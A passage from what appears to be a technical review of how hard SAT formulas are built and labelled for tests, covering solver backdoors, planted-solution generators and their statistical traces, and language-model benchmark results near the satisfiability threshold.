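A single run is therefore a poor measure of how hard a satisfiable formula is. Anyone who labels test items by a solver's conflict count should use the median over many random seeds. The extreme variation between runs may also matter for puzzles such as Sokoban, which a later section covers.

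### Where backdoor size is a poor guide

In *The Backdoor Key*, Ruan, Kautz and Horvitz (2004) found that the size of a problem's backdoor only weakly predicted how long a solver took. They tested 100 Latin squares with erased cells and 100 graph-colouring problems that mixed regular and random connections. For each problem, they collected 100 backdoors and took the median effort of 100 solver runs. Backdoor size had a correlation of 0.42 with the logarithm of effort for the Latin squares and −0.26 for graph colouring, where problems with smaller backdoors tended to take more effort.

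Ruan and colleagues argued that dependence between the variables matters more. Some backdoor variables have only one workable value once the others are set, and unit propagation may not reveal which it is. A solver can make serious mistakes on these variables, whereas either value of the remaining ones still allows a solution. They call the share of such dependent variables in the backdoor the key fraction, and it had correlations of 0.86 and 0.78 with effort.

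The key fraction failed on logistics and circuit problems, though. In most of those instances it was zero, so one could flip any single backdoor variable and still reach a solution. This may partly explain why restarts solved the adder problem so quickly despite its backdoor of 53 variables, since many of the 2⁵³ settings probably lead to a solution.

Kilby and colleagues compared ordinary backdoors with strong ones. On random formulas of 100 or more variables, the size of the smallest ordinary backdoor had almost no correlation with Satz's effort. They could compute strong backdoors only for small formulas. On formulas with 50 variables, the size of the smallest strong backdoor had a correlation of 0.74 with effort when the formula was unsatisfiable, but only 0.37 when it was satisfiable. They also tested a 42-variable formula stating that seven pigeons can fit into six holes, one per hole.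 Satz needed 14,604 search steps to solve it, compared with an average of 380 for random formulas with 50 variables. Its smallest strong backdoor has at least five variables, compared with an average of two for the random formulas.

Even a strong backdoor that is easy to find may not make a formula easier to solve. Hemaspaandra and Narváez (2017) prove this by construction in *Existence versus Exploitation*. Suppose a hard formula has 100 variables, and we add 9,900 more, each in its own clause that forces it to be true. The original 100 are now a strong backdoor containing just 1% of the variables, and anyone can find them by reading the formula, but setting them correctly is as hard as before. The construction requires a backdoor that grows with the formula. If the backdoors had a fixed size, trying all their settings would take polynomial time, so the problem could be NP-complete only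 if P equals NP.

Backdoor size can also overstate a formula's difficulty. Suppose a formula consists of 50 copies of the five-clause formula, each with its own four variables. For the 2-SAT sub-solver, the smallest strong backdoor has 50 variables, one per copy, with 2⁵⁰ joint settings. But a solver can treat the copies separately because they don't interact, so it needs to try at most 100 settings. *SAT Backdoors* (2022) develops a measure called backdoor depth, which accounts for a formula splitting into independent pieces and can stay small even when backdoor size grows without limit.

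### Backdoor size as a setting in a test

Backdoor size is still useful to a test builder because it can vary while the numbers of variables and clauses stay the same. Strong backdoors are a better choice than weak ones because they exist for both SAT and UNSAT formulas and predicted effort better in Kilby and colleagues' results.

To vary backdoor size, one can generate many random formulas of the same size and sort them by the size of their smallest strong backdoor. This is practical only for small formulas. With 50 variables, checking every set of three takes 156,800 runs of the sub-solver per formula, and checking every set of six takes about a billion.

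For larger formulas, the builder can plant the backdoor. Suppose every formula has 200 variables and 854 clauses. The builder picks k variables and samples only clauses that contain at least one of them. These k variables are then a strong backdoor for the 2-SAT sub-solver, and k might be 10 in one batch and 60 in another, even though both batches have a density of 4.27.

This method leaves traces. If k is 10, each chosen variable appears in at least 85 clauses on average, while the average over all 200 variables is about 13. A system could find the backdoor by counting. The share of satisfiable formulas may also change with k, so the builder would have to balance SAT and UNSAT formulas separately within each batch. (Some 2-SAT tests, described later, plant a backbone instead.)

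If the batches are otherwise well matched, a system that searches should need more work as the strong backdoor grows. Its working-out should get longer, and if it has a fixed limit, it should make more mistakes or give up more often. The effect should be clearest on UNSAT formulas, where a lucky guess can't end the search early. On SAT formulas with small backdoors, separate attempts at the same formula may differ greatly in length, and several short attempts may succeed more often than one long one.

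If surface statistics such as the number of clauses and the frequency of each literal are matched, a system that relies on them should do about equally well at every backdoor size. But a system that searches could produce the same flat result if its sub-solver differs from the one used to measure backdoor size. A language model, for example, may easily make some simplifications that unit propagation misses, yet fail at long chains of forced values that a solver can follow reliably. The builder would need to check the effect of backdoor size with more than one sub-solver, and look at the length of the working-out as well as the score.

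There seems to be no published study that varies backdoor size for language models, so these predictions are untested.

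## Can hard problems with known answers be generated without giving the answer away?

A test builder needs the right answer to every formula in the test. They can sample formulas and run a solver on each, but this becomes slow as the formulas grow. Or they can choose the answer first and build a formula around it. This is fast at any size, but the construction can leave traces that reveal the answer to a system that does no search.

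### Why fast generators leave problems out

Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) proved a limit on the fast approach in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*. Their theorem covers any polynomial-time generator that outputs correctly labeled instances of an NP-hard problem. It assumes that NP differs from coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Every SAT formula has a short certificate for "yes", its witness, but nobody has found a type of certificate that is short for every UNSAT formula, and most researchers believe none exists.

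The proof uses the generator's own random choices as the certificate:

1. The generator reads a string of random bits and outputs a formula with a label, say "UNSAT".
2. The string is short, because a program that runs in polynomial time can read only polynomially many bits.
3. Anyone who doubts the label can run the generator again on the same string. If it outputs the same formula and label, the label is right, because the generator never mislabels.
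4. The same check works for formulas with the label "SAT". So every formula the generator can produce has a short certificate for its answer, whichever answer that is.
5. If the generator could produce every formula, all UNSAT formulas would have short certificates, and NP would equal coNP.

Under the assumption, the generator must therefore miss some formulas, and those it produces form an easier sub-problem. For satisfiability, the only formulas it has to miss are UNSAT, because a fast generator can produce any SAT formula by picking a random assignment and then picking clauses that the assignment satisfies.

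Problems that are "easier" in this sense may still be hard. Multiplying two large primes quickly produces a factoring problem with a known answer. Yes-or-no questions about the factors have short certificates for either answer, but no polynomial-time algorithm for factoring on an ordinary computer is publicly known. Similarly, anyone who has the random string can use it to prove the label, but a system that sees only the formula may need a long search to find that string or any other proof. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a model can find a shortcut.

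Yehuda and colleagues also experimented with conjunctive query containment, an NP-complete problem about databases. One query is contained in another if, on every possible database, the second returns everything the first does. For example, "people with a friend who owns a dog" is contained in "people with a friend". The researchers found that common ways of generating these query pairs produce biased data, which makes a trained model look more accurate than it is.

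The theorem alone does not explain this result, because it is about what happens as instances grow, whereas any experiment uses instances of limited size.

### Sampling first and solving afterwards

The theorem does not cover solvers that may take exponential time, and these are fast enough to label tests of moderate size. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (Gal, Ascher and Haber, 2026) measures how long it takes to get one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula by sampling random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold and labeling them with CaDiCaL, a modern CDCL solver. The last column below multiplies these times by 2,500 to estimate the time for a test of 5,000 formulas.

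| Variables | Clauses | Time for one SAT and one UNSAT formula | Time for 5,000 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 426 | 0.009 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 200 | 852 | 0.5 seconds | 22 minutes |
| 250 | 1,064 | 4 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| 500 | 2,129 | about a day (extrapolated) | about 8 years |

Labeling time grows about eightfold for every 50 variables added. A builder with a thousand processors could still label the 500-variable test in a few days, but at 1,000 variables the extrapolated time for a single pair is over 300,000 years.

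The theorem and the time needed to solve formulas are bigger problems for training a network on hard formulas than for testing one, because training needs far more data. At 250 variables, a million pairs would take 47 days on one processor.

Labelling formulas with a solver doesn't make them hard, however. In *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, Richardson and Sabharwal (2022) examined RuleTaker, a popular set of reasoning problems in simple English. Its rules can express very hard problems, but the sampled problems were of the easiest kind, and unit propagation could answer questions like those in the set. Richardson and Sabharwal instead sampled random formulas from the transition region and translated the clauses into English rules. After training on more than 100,000 examples, language models of the BERT and T5 generation scored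 above 90% on some of these problems with up to 70 variables. Models trained on problems with 12 variables stayed far above chance on problems with 30, but their generalisation was limited enough that the researchers concluded they were far from learning a robust deductive algorithm.

Labeling formulas with a solver also doesn't remove regularities that belong to the problem itself. Even among formulas with the same numbers of variables and clauses, some have more variables that appear mostly with one sign. These formulas are more likely to be satisfiable, because setting such a variable to match its more common sign satisfies most of the clauses it appears in. A system that measures this imbalance can predict satisfiability better than chance without any search.

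### What it costs to remove a cue

Zhang, Li and colleagues' puzzles about Alice show how hard it is to remove such regularities. The puzzles are in P, so a simple program can label them all quickly, and the generator theorem doesn't apply. Yet the BERT models that were nearly perfect on one sampler's puzzles failed on the other's.

Sampling uniformly from all possible puzzles would have given almost no variety in size. More than 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 properties and 120 rules, because there are so many more ways to write a large puzzle than a small one. A sampling method that produces a range of sizes therefore has to favour some puzzles over others.

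Zhang, Li and colleagues tried to remove one cue, the number of rules. Of the rules-first puzzles with 80 rules, 92.7% had the answer "true". They discarded puzzles until the answers were balanced at each number of rules up to 80, while keeping the same spread of sizes. They had to generate 5.6 million puzzles, ten times as many as they kept. Balancing up to 110 rules would have taken more than a hundred times as many.

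On six-step puzzles, a model trained on the original data scored 95.5% on the original test and 88.3% on the balanced one, so it had been relying on the number of rules. Balancing the training data to remove this cue raised accuracy on six-step answers-first puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%, but most of the gap remained.

Removing several cues together requires drawing many more puzzles. Among rules-first puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "true". A balanced set can keep the 9.2% that are false and an equal number that are true, so the sampler has to draw about 5.5 puzzles for each one it keeps. If the rules also have a certain average length, 97.5% of the puzzles are true and the sampler has to draw 20 for each one it keeps. If the number of rules is also fixed at 58, 99.1% are true and it has to draw about 56.

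Changing the training can work better than cleaning the data. *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) repeated the BERT experiment with the same result, then trained BART, another language model, on proofs as well as answers. A version that learned to write whole proofs still did badly when the sampler changed. A version that wrote one proof step at a time, working with a symbolic proof checker, was almost perfect on all three test sets, whichever sampler its training data came from. This version relied much less on the cues, though they were still in the data.

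### Planting a solution

The simplest way to avoid running a solver is to plant a solution. The builder picks an assignment at random and samples clauses, rejecting any that the assignment violates. The resulting formula is guaranteed to be satisfiable at any size or density.

Rejecting clauses is a problem because it skews the literals toward the planted solution. Any three variables can form eight clauses, which contain 24 literals in total. The planted solution makes 12 of these true and 12 false. The builder rejects the one clause whose three literals are all false, which leaves 12 true literals and 9 false ones. Jia, Moore and Strain (2005) point out in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* that a literal therefore agrees with the planted solution 4/7 of the time.

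In a formula with 200 variables and 854 clauses, each variable appears about 12.8 times on average, about 7.3 times with the sign that matches the planted solution and 5.5 times with the opposite sign. A system that gives each variable its more common sign will get about 69% of the variables right. With 20 clauses per variable, it will get about 87% right.

The same imbalance can reveal whether a formula is satisfiable. Suppose half of a test consists of planted formulas of this size and the other half of ordinary random formulas that a solver has found to be UNSAT. For each variable, take the difference between its negated and unnegated counts, square it, and add up the squares. The total averages 2,562 for ordinary random formulas, which is the number of literals in the formula, and about 3,230 for planted ones. By a rough calculation, a rule that answers "SAT" when the total is above 2,870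 will be right about 88% of the time, even though every formula has the same density.

Planting also favours formulas with many solutions, which are often much easier to solve. A formula with 1,000 solutions can arise from 1,000 different planted assignments, so the generator is 1,000 times as likely to produce it as a formula with one. *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, by Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, compared planted and ordinary random formulas with at least 1,000 variables and densities from 20 to 60. The solver zChaff made between 100 and 100,000 times fewer choices on the planted ones. The two kinds were about equally hard for another solver, Satz, because it always tries "false" first and so gains nothing from the imbalance.

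### Hiding the planted solution

Achlioptas and colleagues proposed cancelling the imbalance by planting two opposite solutions, an assignment and its complement, which flips every variable. The builder now rejects clauses whose literals are all true as well as those whose literals are all false. The six remaining clauses have nine true and nine false literals, so counting signs reveals nothing. At high densities, the resulting formulas were almost as hard for zChaff as random ones without a planted solution.

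But anyone who knows this method was used can exploit it. Both planted solutions satisfy every clause, so each solution makes at least one literal in every clause true and at least one false. For a clause such as "a, or b, or c", a solver can add "not a, or not b, or not c" without losing either planted solution. This doubles the number of clauses and makes wrong branches fail sooner.

Jia and colleagues went back to a single planted solution and changed how often each type of clause appears. A clause with t true literals gets a weight of qᵗ, where q is a number below 1, so clauses that the solution satisfies several times over become rarer. For each set of three variables, three clauses have one true literal, three have two, and one has three. The numbers of true and false literals balance when

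3q = 3q² + 3q³,

because a clause with one true literal has one more false literal than true, a clause with two has one more true than false, and a clause with three has three more true than false. Dividing by 3q gives q² + q = 1, so q is about 0.618.

For zChaff, these balanced formulas were about as hard as random ones and were hardest near the satisfiability threshold. They were also hard for WalkSAT, a program that starts from a random assignment and repeatedly changes a variable in a violated clause. WalkSAT's running time grew exponentially with the number of variables on the balanced formulas, but only polynomially on formulas with two opposite planted solutions.

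Making q smaller produces formulas in which most literals disagree with the planted solution, so solvers that follow the majority search in the wrong place. With q at 0.4 and a density above 5, WalkSAT could not realistically solve formulas with only 200 variables. However, a network trained on such formulas could learn to choose the less common sign for each variable. When q is 0.3, literals agree with the solution only 42% of the time, so this rule works slightly better than choosing the more common sign does after simple planting. *Community-based 3-SAT Formulas with a Predefined Solution* (2019) describes a later variant that is even harder for local search programs, but that doesn't rule out a network learning this kind of rule.

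Even the balanced formulas contain a signal in pairs of literals. Two literals in the same clause have the same truth value under the planted solution about 38% of the time, rather than 50%. This signal is harder to use because most pairs of variables never appear together in a clause. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) classifies planting methods by the smallest number of literals in a clause that together reveal a signal. It proves that a broad class of statistical algorithms needs many more clauses when this number is higher.

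Only one way of planting a solution in 3-SAT leaves no signal in the counts of single literals or pairs. The builder uses only clauses in which the solution makes one or three literals true, choosing equally among the four possible patterns of true and false literals. But every clause then has an odd number of true literals, so anyone who knows the method can read each clause as a parity equation and solve the system by Gaussian elimination, described earlier.

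### Planting a contradiction

Planting a solution produces only satisfiable (SAT) formulas, and a test also needs unsatisfiable (UNSAT) ones. The fast way to make those is to plant a contradiction, a small set of clauses that no assignment can satisfy, and surround it with other clauses.

The generator that Gal and colleagues built to provide training data makes both satisfiable (SAT) and unsatisfiable (UNSAT) formulas. For SAT formulas, it plants a solution and matches several statistics of an existing benchmark, including how many literals in each clause are true. For UNSAT 3-SAT formulas, it picks three variables and adds all eight possible clauses on them. It makes a pair of formulas with 250 variables in 9 milliseconds, compared with 4 seconds for CaDiCaL.

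These contradictions would be very easy to spot. In a random formula with 200 variables and 854 clauses, the expected number of pairs of clauses with the same three variables is about 0.28, so most formulas have no such pair. A program that looks for eight clauses on the same three variables would identify essentially every UNSAT formula from this generator without search.

Gal and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which passes information between connected variables and clauses, on 10,000 generated formulas. It reached 64.0% accuracy on small formulas labelled by a solver, half of which were satisfiable. The researchers acknowledge that models may learn quirks of the generator. The low score is consistent with the network having learned such quirks, but the network may also have been too weak for the task.

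### Pairs that differ by one literal

The clearest evidence on planted contradictions comes from *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018), which describes training the same kind of network on data from two generators. One generator was designed to produce formulas whose answers could not be predicted from crude statistics. It adds random clauses one at a time and calls a solver after each, until the formula becomes UNSAT. It then reverses the sign of one literal in the last clause. This makes the formula SAT again, because every solution of the earlier clauses makes every literal in the last clause false and therefore satisfies the reversed literal.

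The two formulas have the same numbers of variables and clauses, and differ in one literal out of about a thousand. The network trained on these pairs, NeuroSAT, classified 85% of new 40-variable formulas correctly. For 70% of the satisfiable formulas, the researchers could read a satisfying assignment from its internal values. An LSTM, a standard network for sequences, did not exceed 50% accuracy even on its training data.

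The other generator also produced pairs that differed in one literal, but every UNSAT formula contained one of three small contradictions, each made up of three to nine clauses. The SAT formula in each pair contained the same clauses with one sign reversed. The network trained on these pairs, NeuroUNSAT, was right 100% of the time. It appeared to have memorised the three patterns, and Selsam and colleagues found no evidence that it had learned a general way to prove formulas UNSAT.

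NeuroUNSAT thus scored higher than NeuroSAT by using a method that would be useless on most other UNSAT formulas. This was possible even though the two formulas differed by only one literal, because that literal was part of a recognisable pattern. In NeuroSAT's data, by contrast, whether the last literal causes a contradiction depends on all the other clauses.

Even that generator can leave a trace. In the UNSAT version, every literal in the last clause has the opposite sign to the one its variable needs in all solutions of the earlier clauses. It will therefore tend to go against the majority of that variable's other appearances. A system that knows which clause came last could use this to guess the verdict, so a builder who presents the formulas as text should shuffle the clauses. (NeuroSAT itself never sees their order.)

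### What this means for a test

For a test of a few thousand formulas, a builder can avoid planting by using a solver to find the answers for formulas of up to a few hundred variables. That is far beyond the 40-variable formulas on which NeuroSAT made mistakes. The generator theorem is a practical obstacle only for formulas too large for a solver. At that size, a builder can still use balanced planting to make reliable SAT formulas and ask for a witness, but UNSAT formulas with known answers must come from a construction that provides a short proof. Contradictory parity equations are one option, but a system that recognises them doesn't need to search.

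How much a trace matters also depends on what the tested system was trained on. BERT and NeuroUNSAT, for example, learned from many examples made the same way as the test. A general language model that has never trained on a generator's output can't have learned that generator's particular quirks, although it could still count clauses or follow the more common sign of each variable. Once a generator is public, developers can use it to make unlimited training data, whether or not they mean to prepare for the test. Testing on formulas from a different generator could reveal a shortcut learned this way, as it did for BERT, but fresh formulas from the same generator would not.

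## How do language models do across the satisfiability threshold?

If a language model solves formulas by search, it should do worst near the threshold, where a solver's effort peaks. Hazra and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this. They generated 60,000 random 3-SAT formulas with 3 to 10 variables and densities from 1 to 11, and gave the models about 5,000 of them. They used a solver, MiniSAT, to determine whether each formula was satisfiable, and another program to count its solutions.

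The models received the formulas either as the restaurant puzzles described earlier or as lists of clauses, where [-9, 10, -7] means "not 9, or 10, or not 7". In the decision version, they only had to say whether a solution existed, while in the solution-finding version they had to produce one or report that there was none.

### What happened near the threshold

Four of the models were ordinary chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. They did well at low and high densities in the solution-finding version, but their accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region, where some formulas are SAT and others UNSAT. Adding three worked examples to the prompt made no difference there. Their accuracy followed a similar curve in the decision version, and all four often called UNSAT formulas satisfiable.

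The fifth model, DeepSeek R1, shares a base model with V3 but has extra training in long written reasoning. Its accuracy also fell in the hard region, but was still higher there than the other models' accuracy in the easy regions.

For satisfiable formulas only, Hazra and colleagues then compared accuracy with the share of assignments that are solutions. The ordinary models did better when this share was larger, both inside and outside the hard region. R1's accuracy did not depend on the share.

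The same test was run on two easier problems, 2-SAT and Horn-SAT. In Horn-SAT, each clause has at most one literal without a "not", so a program can solve it by starting with every variable false and changing only those that a clause forces to be true. The ordinary models' accuracy dipped around the 2-SAT threshold at density 1 and followed no clear pattern on Horn-SAT. R1 was nearly perfect on both. However, about 84% of the formulas in each collection were UNSAT, so always answering "no solution" would also have scored well overall, though not at low densities.

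An earlier version of the study, *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-4 Turbo and several older models. GPT-4 Turbo also fell to about 10% in the hard region, and the researchers concluded that language models were incapable of true reasoning. In the 2025 version, they wrote that R1 showed signs of having learned the underlying reasoning and might be a step change. They suggested the cause was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of training it to imitate text.

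### Did the models run out of statistical cues?

Hazra and colleagues explain the dip by saying that ordinary models rely on statistical patterns, which work in the easy regions but are weak or absent near the threshold. This is plausible at high densities. Nearly every formula there is UNSAT, and "no solution" counts as a correct answer even in the solution-finding version, so a model can score well by answering "no solution" to any long formula. Some models did something like this, declaring large formulas unsatisfiable on the grounds that they were too complex to work through.

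At low densities, a model doesn't need such a cue. With 10 variables and 10 clauses, about 26% of all assignments are solutions, and a random assignment violates only 1.25 clauses on average. A model that picks values and then repairs a clause or two will often succeed with little or no backtracking. This isn't a learned shortcut, because any assignment that passes the check is correct regardless of how the formula was sampled.

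Guessing and repairing fails near the threshold because solutions are rare there. With 10 variables and 43 clauses, an average of only about three of the 1,024 possible assignments (0.3%) are solutions. A model that used this method would therefore do well at low density and badly near the threshold without using any statistical pattern. The ordinary models did better on formulas with many solutions, which fits this explanation.

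The 2-SAT results also suggest that the dip has little to do with how hard the problem is for a solver. 2-SAT is easy on both sides of its threshold, yet the ordinary models' accuracy still dipped near it. Near the threshold in both 2-SAT and 3-SAT, solutions are scarce and the number of clauses no longer indicates whether a formula is satisfiable.

An accuracy of 10% is also surprisingly low for a system that uses a cue to guess whether a formula is satisfiable. Since the hard region contains both SAT and UNSAT formulas, always answering "no solution" would probably have scored higher. The models seem to have kept proposing assignments that didn't work.

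### Mistakes in bookkeeping

Simple slips may account for part of the drop. Suppose a model misreads or omits one clause in 20. It will get through 10 clauses without a mistake 60% of the time, but 43 clauses only 11%. Mistakes also matter more near the threshold, where a slightly wrong assignment is unlikely to be another solution. They do less harm at high densities, because a model that reaches a contradiction by mistake will still give the right verdict. Slips could therefore produce a dip near the threshold even in a model that can search.

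*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) varies both the number of variables and the clause density. It lists incomplete assignments and overlooked clauses among the typical failures on more complex formulas.

Formulas that need no search provide clearer evidence. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, tested seven open models on several kinds of structured 2-SAT formula. In one kind, some variables are free, and each of the others must equal a particular free variable or its negation. A solver can give the free variables any values and work out the rest without backtracking.

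The table shows how two of the stronger models did on these formulas, all of which are satisfiable. Each row covers ten formulas in six wordings.

| Clauses | GPT-OSS-120B: correct verdict | GPT-OSS-120B: valid assignment | Qwen3-Next-80B: correct verdict | Qwen3-Next-80B: valid assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 83.3% | 100% | 91.7% |
| 20 | 100% | 50.0% | 100% | 63.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 8.3% |

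The share of valid assignments fell below 10% on a task that only requires tracking which variables match. Running out of space probably doesn't explain the drop, since the researchers counted cut-off answers as wrong and the verdicts were almost always right.

Length alone doesn't explain the failures either. In another kind of formula, the researchers planted a backbone by adding pairs of clauses such as "a, or b" and "a, or not b", which together force a to be true. GPT-OSS-120B still gave valid assignments for 83.3% of these formulas at 100 clauses. A value settled by one pair of clauses may be easier to keep track of than many variables that depend on each other.

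Es-sebbani and colleagues did not test R1. Its nearly perfect 2-SAT results were on formulas with at most 10 variables and may not carry over to longer formulas.

### What R1's result supports

R1 did no worse on formulas with few solutions, unlike the other models, so it probably wasn't finding solutions by luck. A method that systematically rules out possibilities should find a single solution about as reliably as one of many, as long as it has enough space to finish.

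But the formulas were so small that a simple systematic method would have been enough. In the collection the test drew from, 40% of the formulas had six or fewer variables, and thus at most 64 possible assignments. Clauses could also repeat, so some of the smallest formulas had few distinct constraints. In the 2024 version, up to about 40% of possible assignments worked for some formulas in the hard region.

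Even the largest formulas R1 was given may require little backtracking. They had at most 10 variables, and the solver Satz solved more than a quarter of 20-variable formulas near the threshold without making any choices. R1 could therefore have reached its accuracy by backtracking, by listing every assignment, or by following forced values after one or two lucky choices. A later section examines its written working, which looks like a backtracking search.

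Hazra and colleagues also gave R1 a larger token limit. It could use up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning in addition to its answer, while the other models had between 8,000 and 16,000 for reasoning and answer combined. Going through all 1,024 assignments of a 10-variable formula takes about 8,000 clause checks, because a random assignment violates one clause in eight, so a checker that stops at the first violation needs about eight checks per assignment. V3, with 8,000 tokens, could not have written out all these checks, and R1 would have had only about four tokens for each.

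However, the limit may not have held the other models back. Their answers stayed about the same length regardless of formula length, which suggests that they usually finished before reaching the limit. R1's output grew with the length of the input. Hazra and colleagues took its longer reasoning on harder formulas as a sign that it was searching, but the reasoning stayed long at densities well above the threshold, where a solver's effort falls. They explain that R1 often tried several strategies before concluding that a formula was UNSAT.

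### Tests that use size instead of density

Other benchmarks make their SAT problems harder by making them longer. *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to turn formulas into 2,100 puzzles, each a short story with conditions such as "Either Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz". A model has to decide whether all the conditions can be true at once. The benchmark counts a puzzle as hard if it has 31 to 50 clauses, whatever its density.

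The table gives verdict accuracy for five of the 22 models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | All puzzles | Hard puzzles | Hard, SAT only | Hard, UNSAT only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 89.4% | 78.0% | 91.1% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.5% | 77.5% | 71.4% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 84.0% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.7% | 62.3% | 82.5% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | 58.2% | 50.0% | 81.1% | 18.9% |

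GPT-4o answered "satisfiable" for 81.1% of the hard satisfiable puzzles and 81.1% of the hard unsatisfiable ones, so its answers did not distinguish between them. Of the two best models, o4-mini accepted many puzzles that had no solution, while R1 more often rejected puzzles that had one.

Many of the UNSAT puzzles probably don't require an exhaustive search, although Wei and colleagues suggest that these puzzles are harder because a model may have to try every possible assignment. On average, they have 35.8 variables and only 20.6 clauses, and a random 3-SAT formula with fewer clauses than variables is almost always satisfiable. The UNSAT puzzles must therefore contain shorter clauses or some other special structure. In the UNSAT example that the researchers work through, two of the four clauses have a single literal, and unit propagation reaches the contradiction without making any choices.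 A puzzle in the hard set may thus require little search, even if it takes a lot of reading.

This could explain why V3 and R1 are only about five points apart on SATBench's hard puzzles but far apart in Hazra and colleagues' hard region. The tasks also differ in what they count as correct, since SATBench's main score requires only a verdict. When Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o check five models' explanations, it found that o4-mini gave the right verdict on 95.0% of SAT puzzles but a valid assignment on only 73.2%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 83.0% and 46.1%. The true rates of valid assignments may be somewhat higher, because the checker treated any variable a model didn't mention as false.

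*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) includes SAT among the ten tasks in its "Hard Suite", which it describes as NP-complete, but the formulas are small. The main description gives 3 to 8 variables and 5 to 20 clauses, while a more detailed one gives 4 to 12 variables and 2.5 to 4.5 clauses per variable. With 8 variables there are only 256 assignments, and about 7% of them satisfy a random formula with 20 clauses.

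The generator plants a solution, and when that solution violates a clause, it changes one of the clause's literals to make the clause true. About 54% of literals then agree with the planted solution, slightly fewer than the 57% from simple planting, which rejects violated clauses. Setting each variable to match its more common sign therefore still guesses the planted values better than chance. Every formula is satisfiable, so the model has to give an assignment and can't score by guessing whether a solution exists.

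BeyondBench's best-known scores, 71.68% for GPT-5 and 56.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Hard Suite, are averages that also cover tasks such as Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, so they are a poor measure of performance on SAT in particular.

### Which models these results cover

The strongest models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. They include o4-mini on SATBench and GPT-5 on BeyondBench and in the study by Zhang, Chen and Chen, whose density sweep with 75-variable formulas comes up in the next section. Hazra and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro as an extra comparison, and it did better than the ordinary models on 3-SAT, 2-SAT and Horn-SAT.

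There seem to be no published results of this kind for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. Older scores are a poor guide to how these models would do, because further training and more space for reasoning were enough to make R1 do better than V3. The 2024 conclusion that language models can't reason through 3-SAT also no longer held once the same researchers tested R1.

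Running such a test on current models also requires controlling the models' access to tools. When Hazra and colleagues let GPT-4 Turbo translate the restaurant puzzles into formulas and pass them to MiniSAT, its accuracy rose to nearly 100% at every density. A model that can run code could do the same, and its score would then measure translation instead of search.

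## Can matched pairs, checked solutions and rewording expose guessing?

A model that calls every formula satisfiable gets all the SAT formulas right and all the UNSAT ones wrong, so its score depends on the share of SAT formulas in the test. Zhang, Chen and Chen found that many language models come close to doing this and designed a test on which such a model scores zero.

### A density sweep with 75 variables

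The first experiment used random 3-SAT formulas of 75 variables, 320 at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5, with the correct answers found by MiniSat. Most models called nearly all the formulas satisfiable, whatever the density. Their accuracy was therefore close to 100% at density 3.5, where "satisfiable" is the right answer, and close to zero from density 5.0 upwards. GPT-5 and o1 were much more accurate than the rest at high density. Only GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" steadily less often as density rose, but its answers shifted at higher densities and more gradually than the correct ones.

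Hazra and colleagues instead found that ordinary models did badly near the threshold and recovered at higher densities. Both results could come from models guessing with different default answers. A model that always answers "satisfiable" keeps getting worse as density rises, while one that switches to "no solution" on long formulas recovers once nearly all of them are unsatisfiable. Zhang, Chen and Chen may also have stopped at too low a density to see a recovery, since Hazra and colleagues went up to density 11, using at most 10 variables.

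The prompt also asked each model how many choices and backtracks it had made. MiniSat's median number of choices peaked near the threshold, but most models' reported numbers stayed low or varied without peaking there. This is weak evidence that the models weren't searching, because a model can report a number without counting anything. The prompt also told models to output only their results, so those that don't reason before answering may have written out few steps.

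In a second experiment, Zhang, Chen and Chen kept only UNSAT formulas with densities between 3.5 and 4.0. A rule based on density would classify most of the larger ones as satisfiable. Accuracy fell sharply from 25 variables upwards, and models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku got almost all the larger formulas wrong. GPT-5, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model did better, but their accuracy also fell as the formulas grew. A model could get full marks on this test alone by always answering "unsatisfiable", which is the opposite weakness to that of an all-SAT test.

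### Scoring formulas in pairs

The researchers therefore gave each UNSAT formula a SAT partner. They reversed the sign of one literal, replaced a literal with another variable or deleted a clause, and stopped as soon as MiniSat found the formula satisfiable. Most or all pairs therefore differ by one small edit, and their densities are almost identical. The researchers made 70 pairs at each size. The model saw each formula separately, and a pair counted as correct only if both verdicts were right. Zhang, Chen and Chen call the share of correct pairs the Accurate Differentiation Rate, or pair score. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had already used the same rule in *SATQuest* to discourage guessing.

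Let s be the share of SAT formulas a model gets right and u the share of UNSAT formulas. The pair score can't exceed s or u, because every pair that counts needs a right answer of each kind. For the lower limit, note that the model gets the SAT formula wrong in a share 1 − s of the pairs and the UNSAT formula wrong in a share 1 − u. If these mistakes never fall in the same pair, they spoil (1 − s) + (1 − u) of the pairs and leave s + u − 1. If they overlap, more pairs survive. So

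max(0, s + u − 1) ≤ pair score ≤ min(s, u).

| System | s | u | Accuracy | Possible pair scores | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers SAT | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
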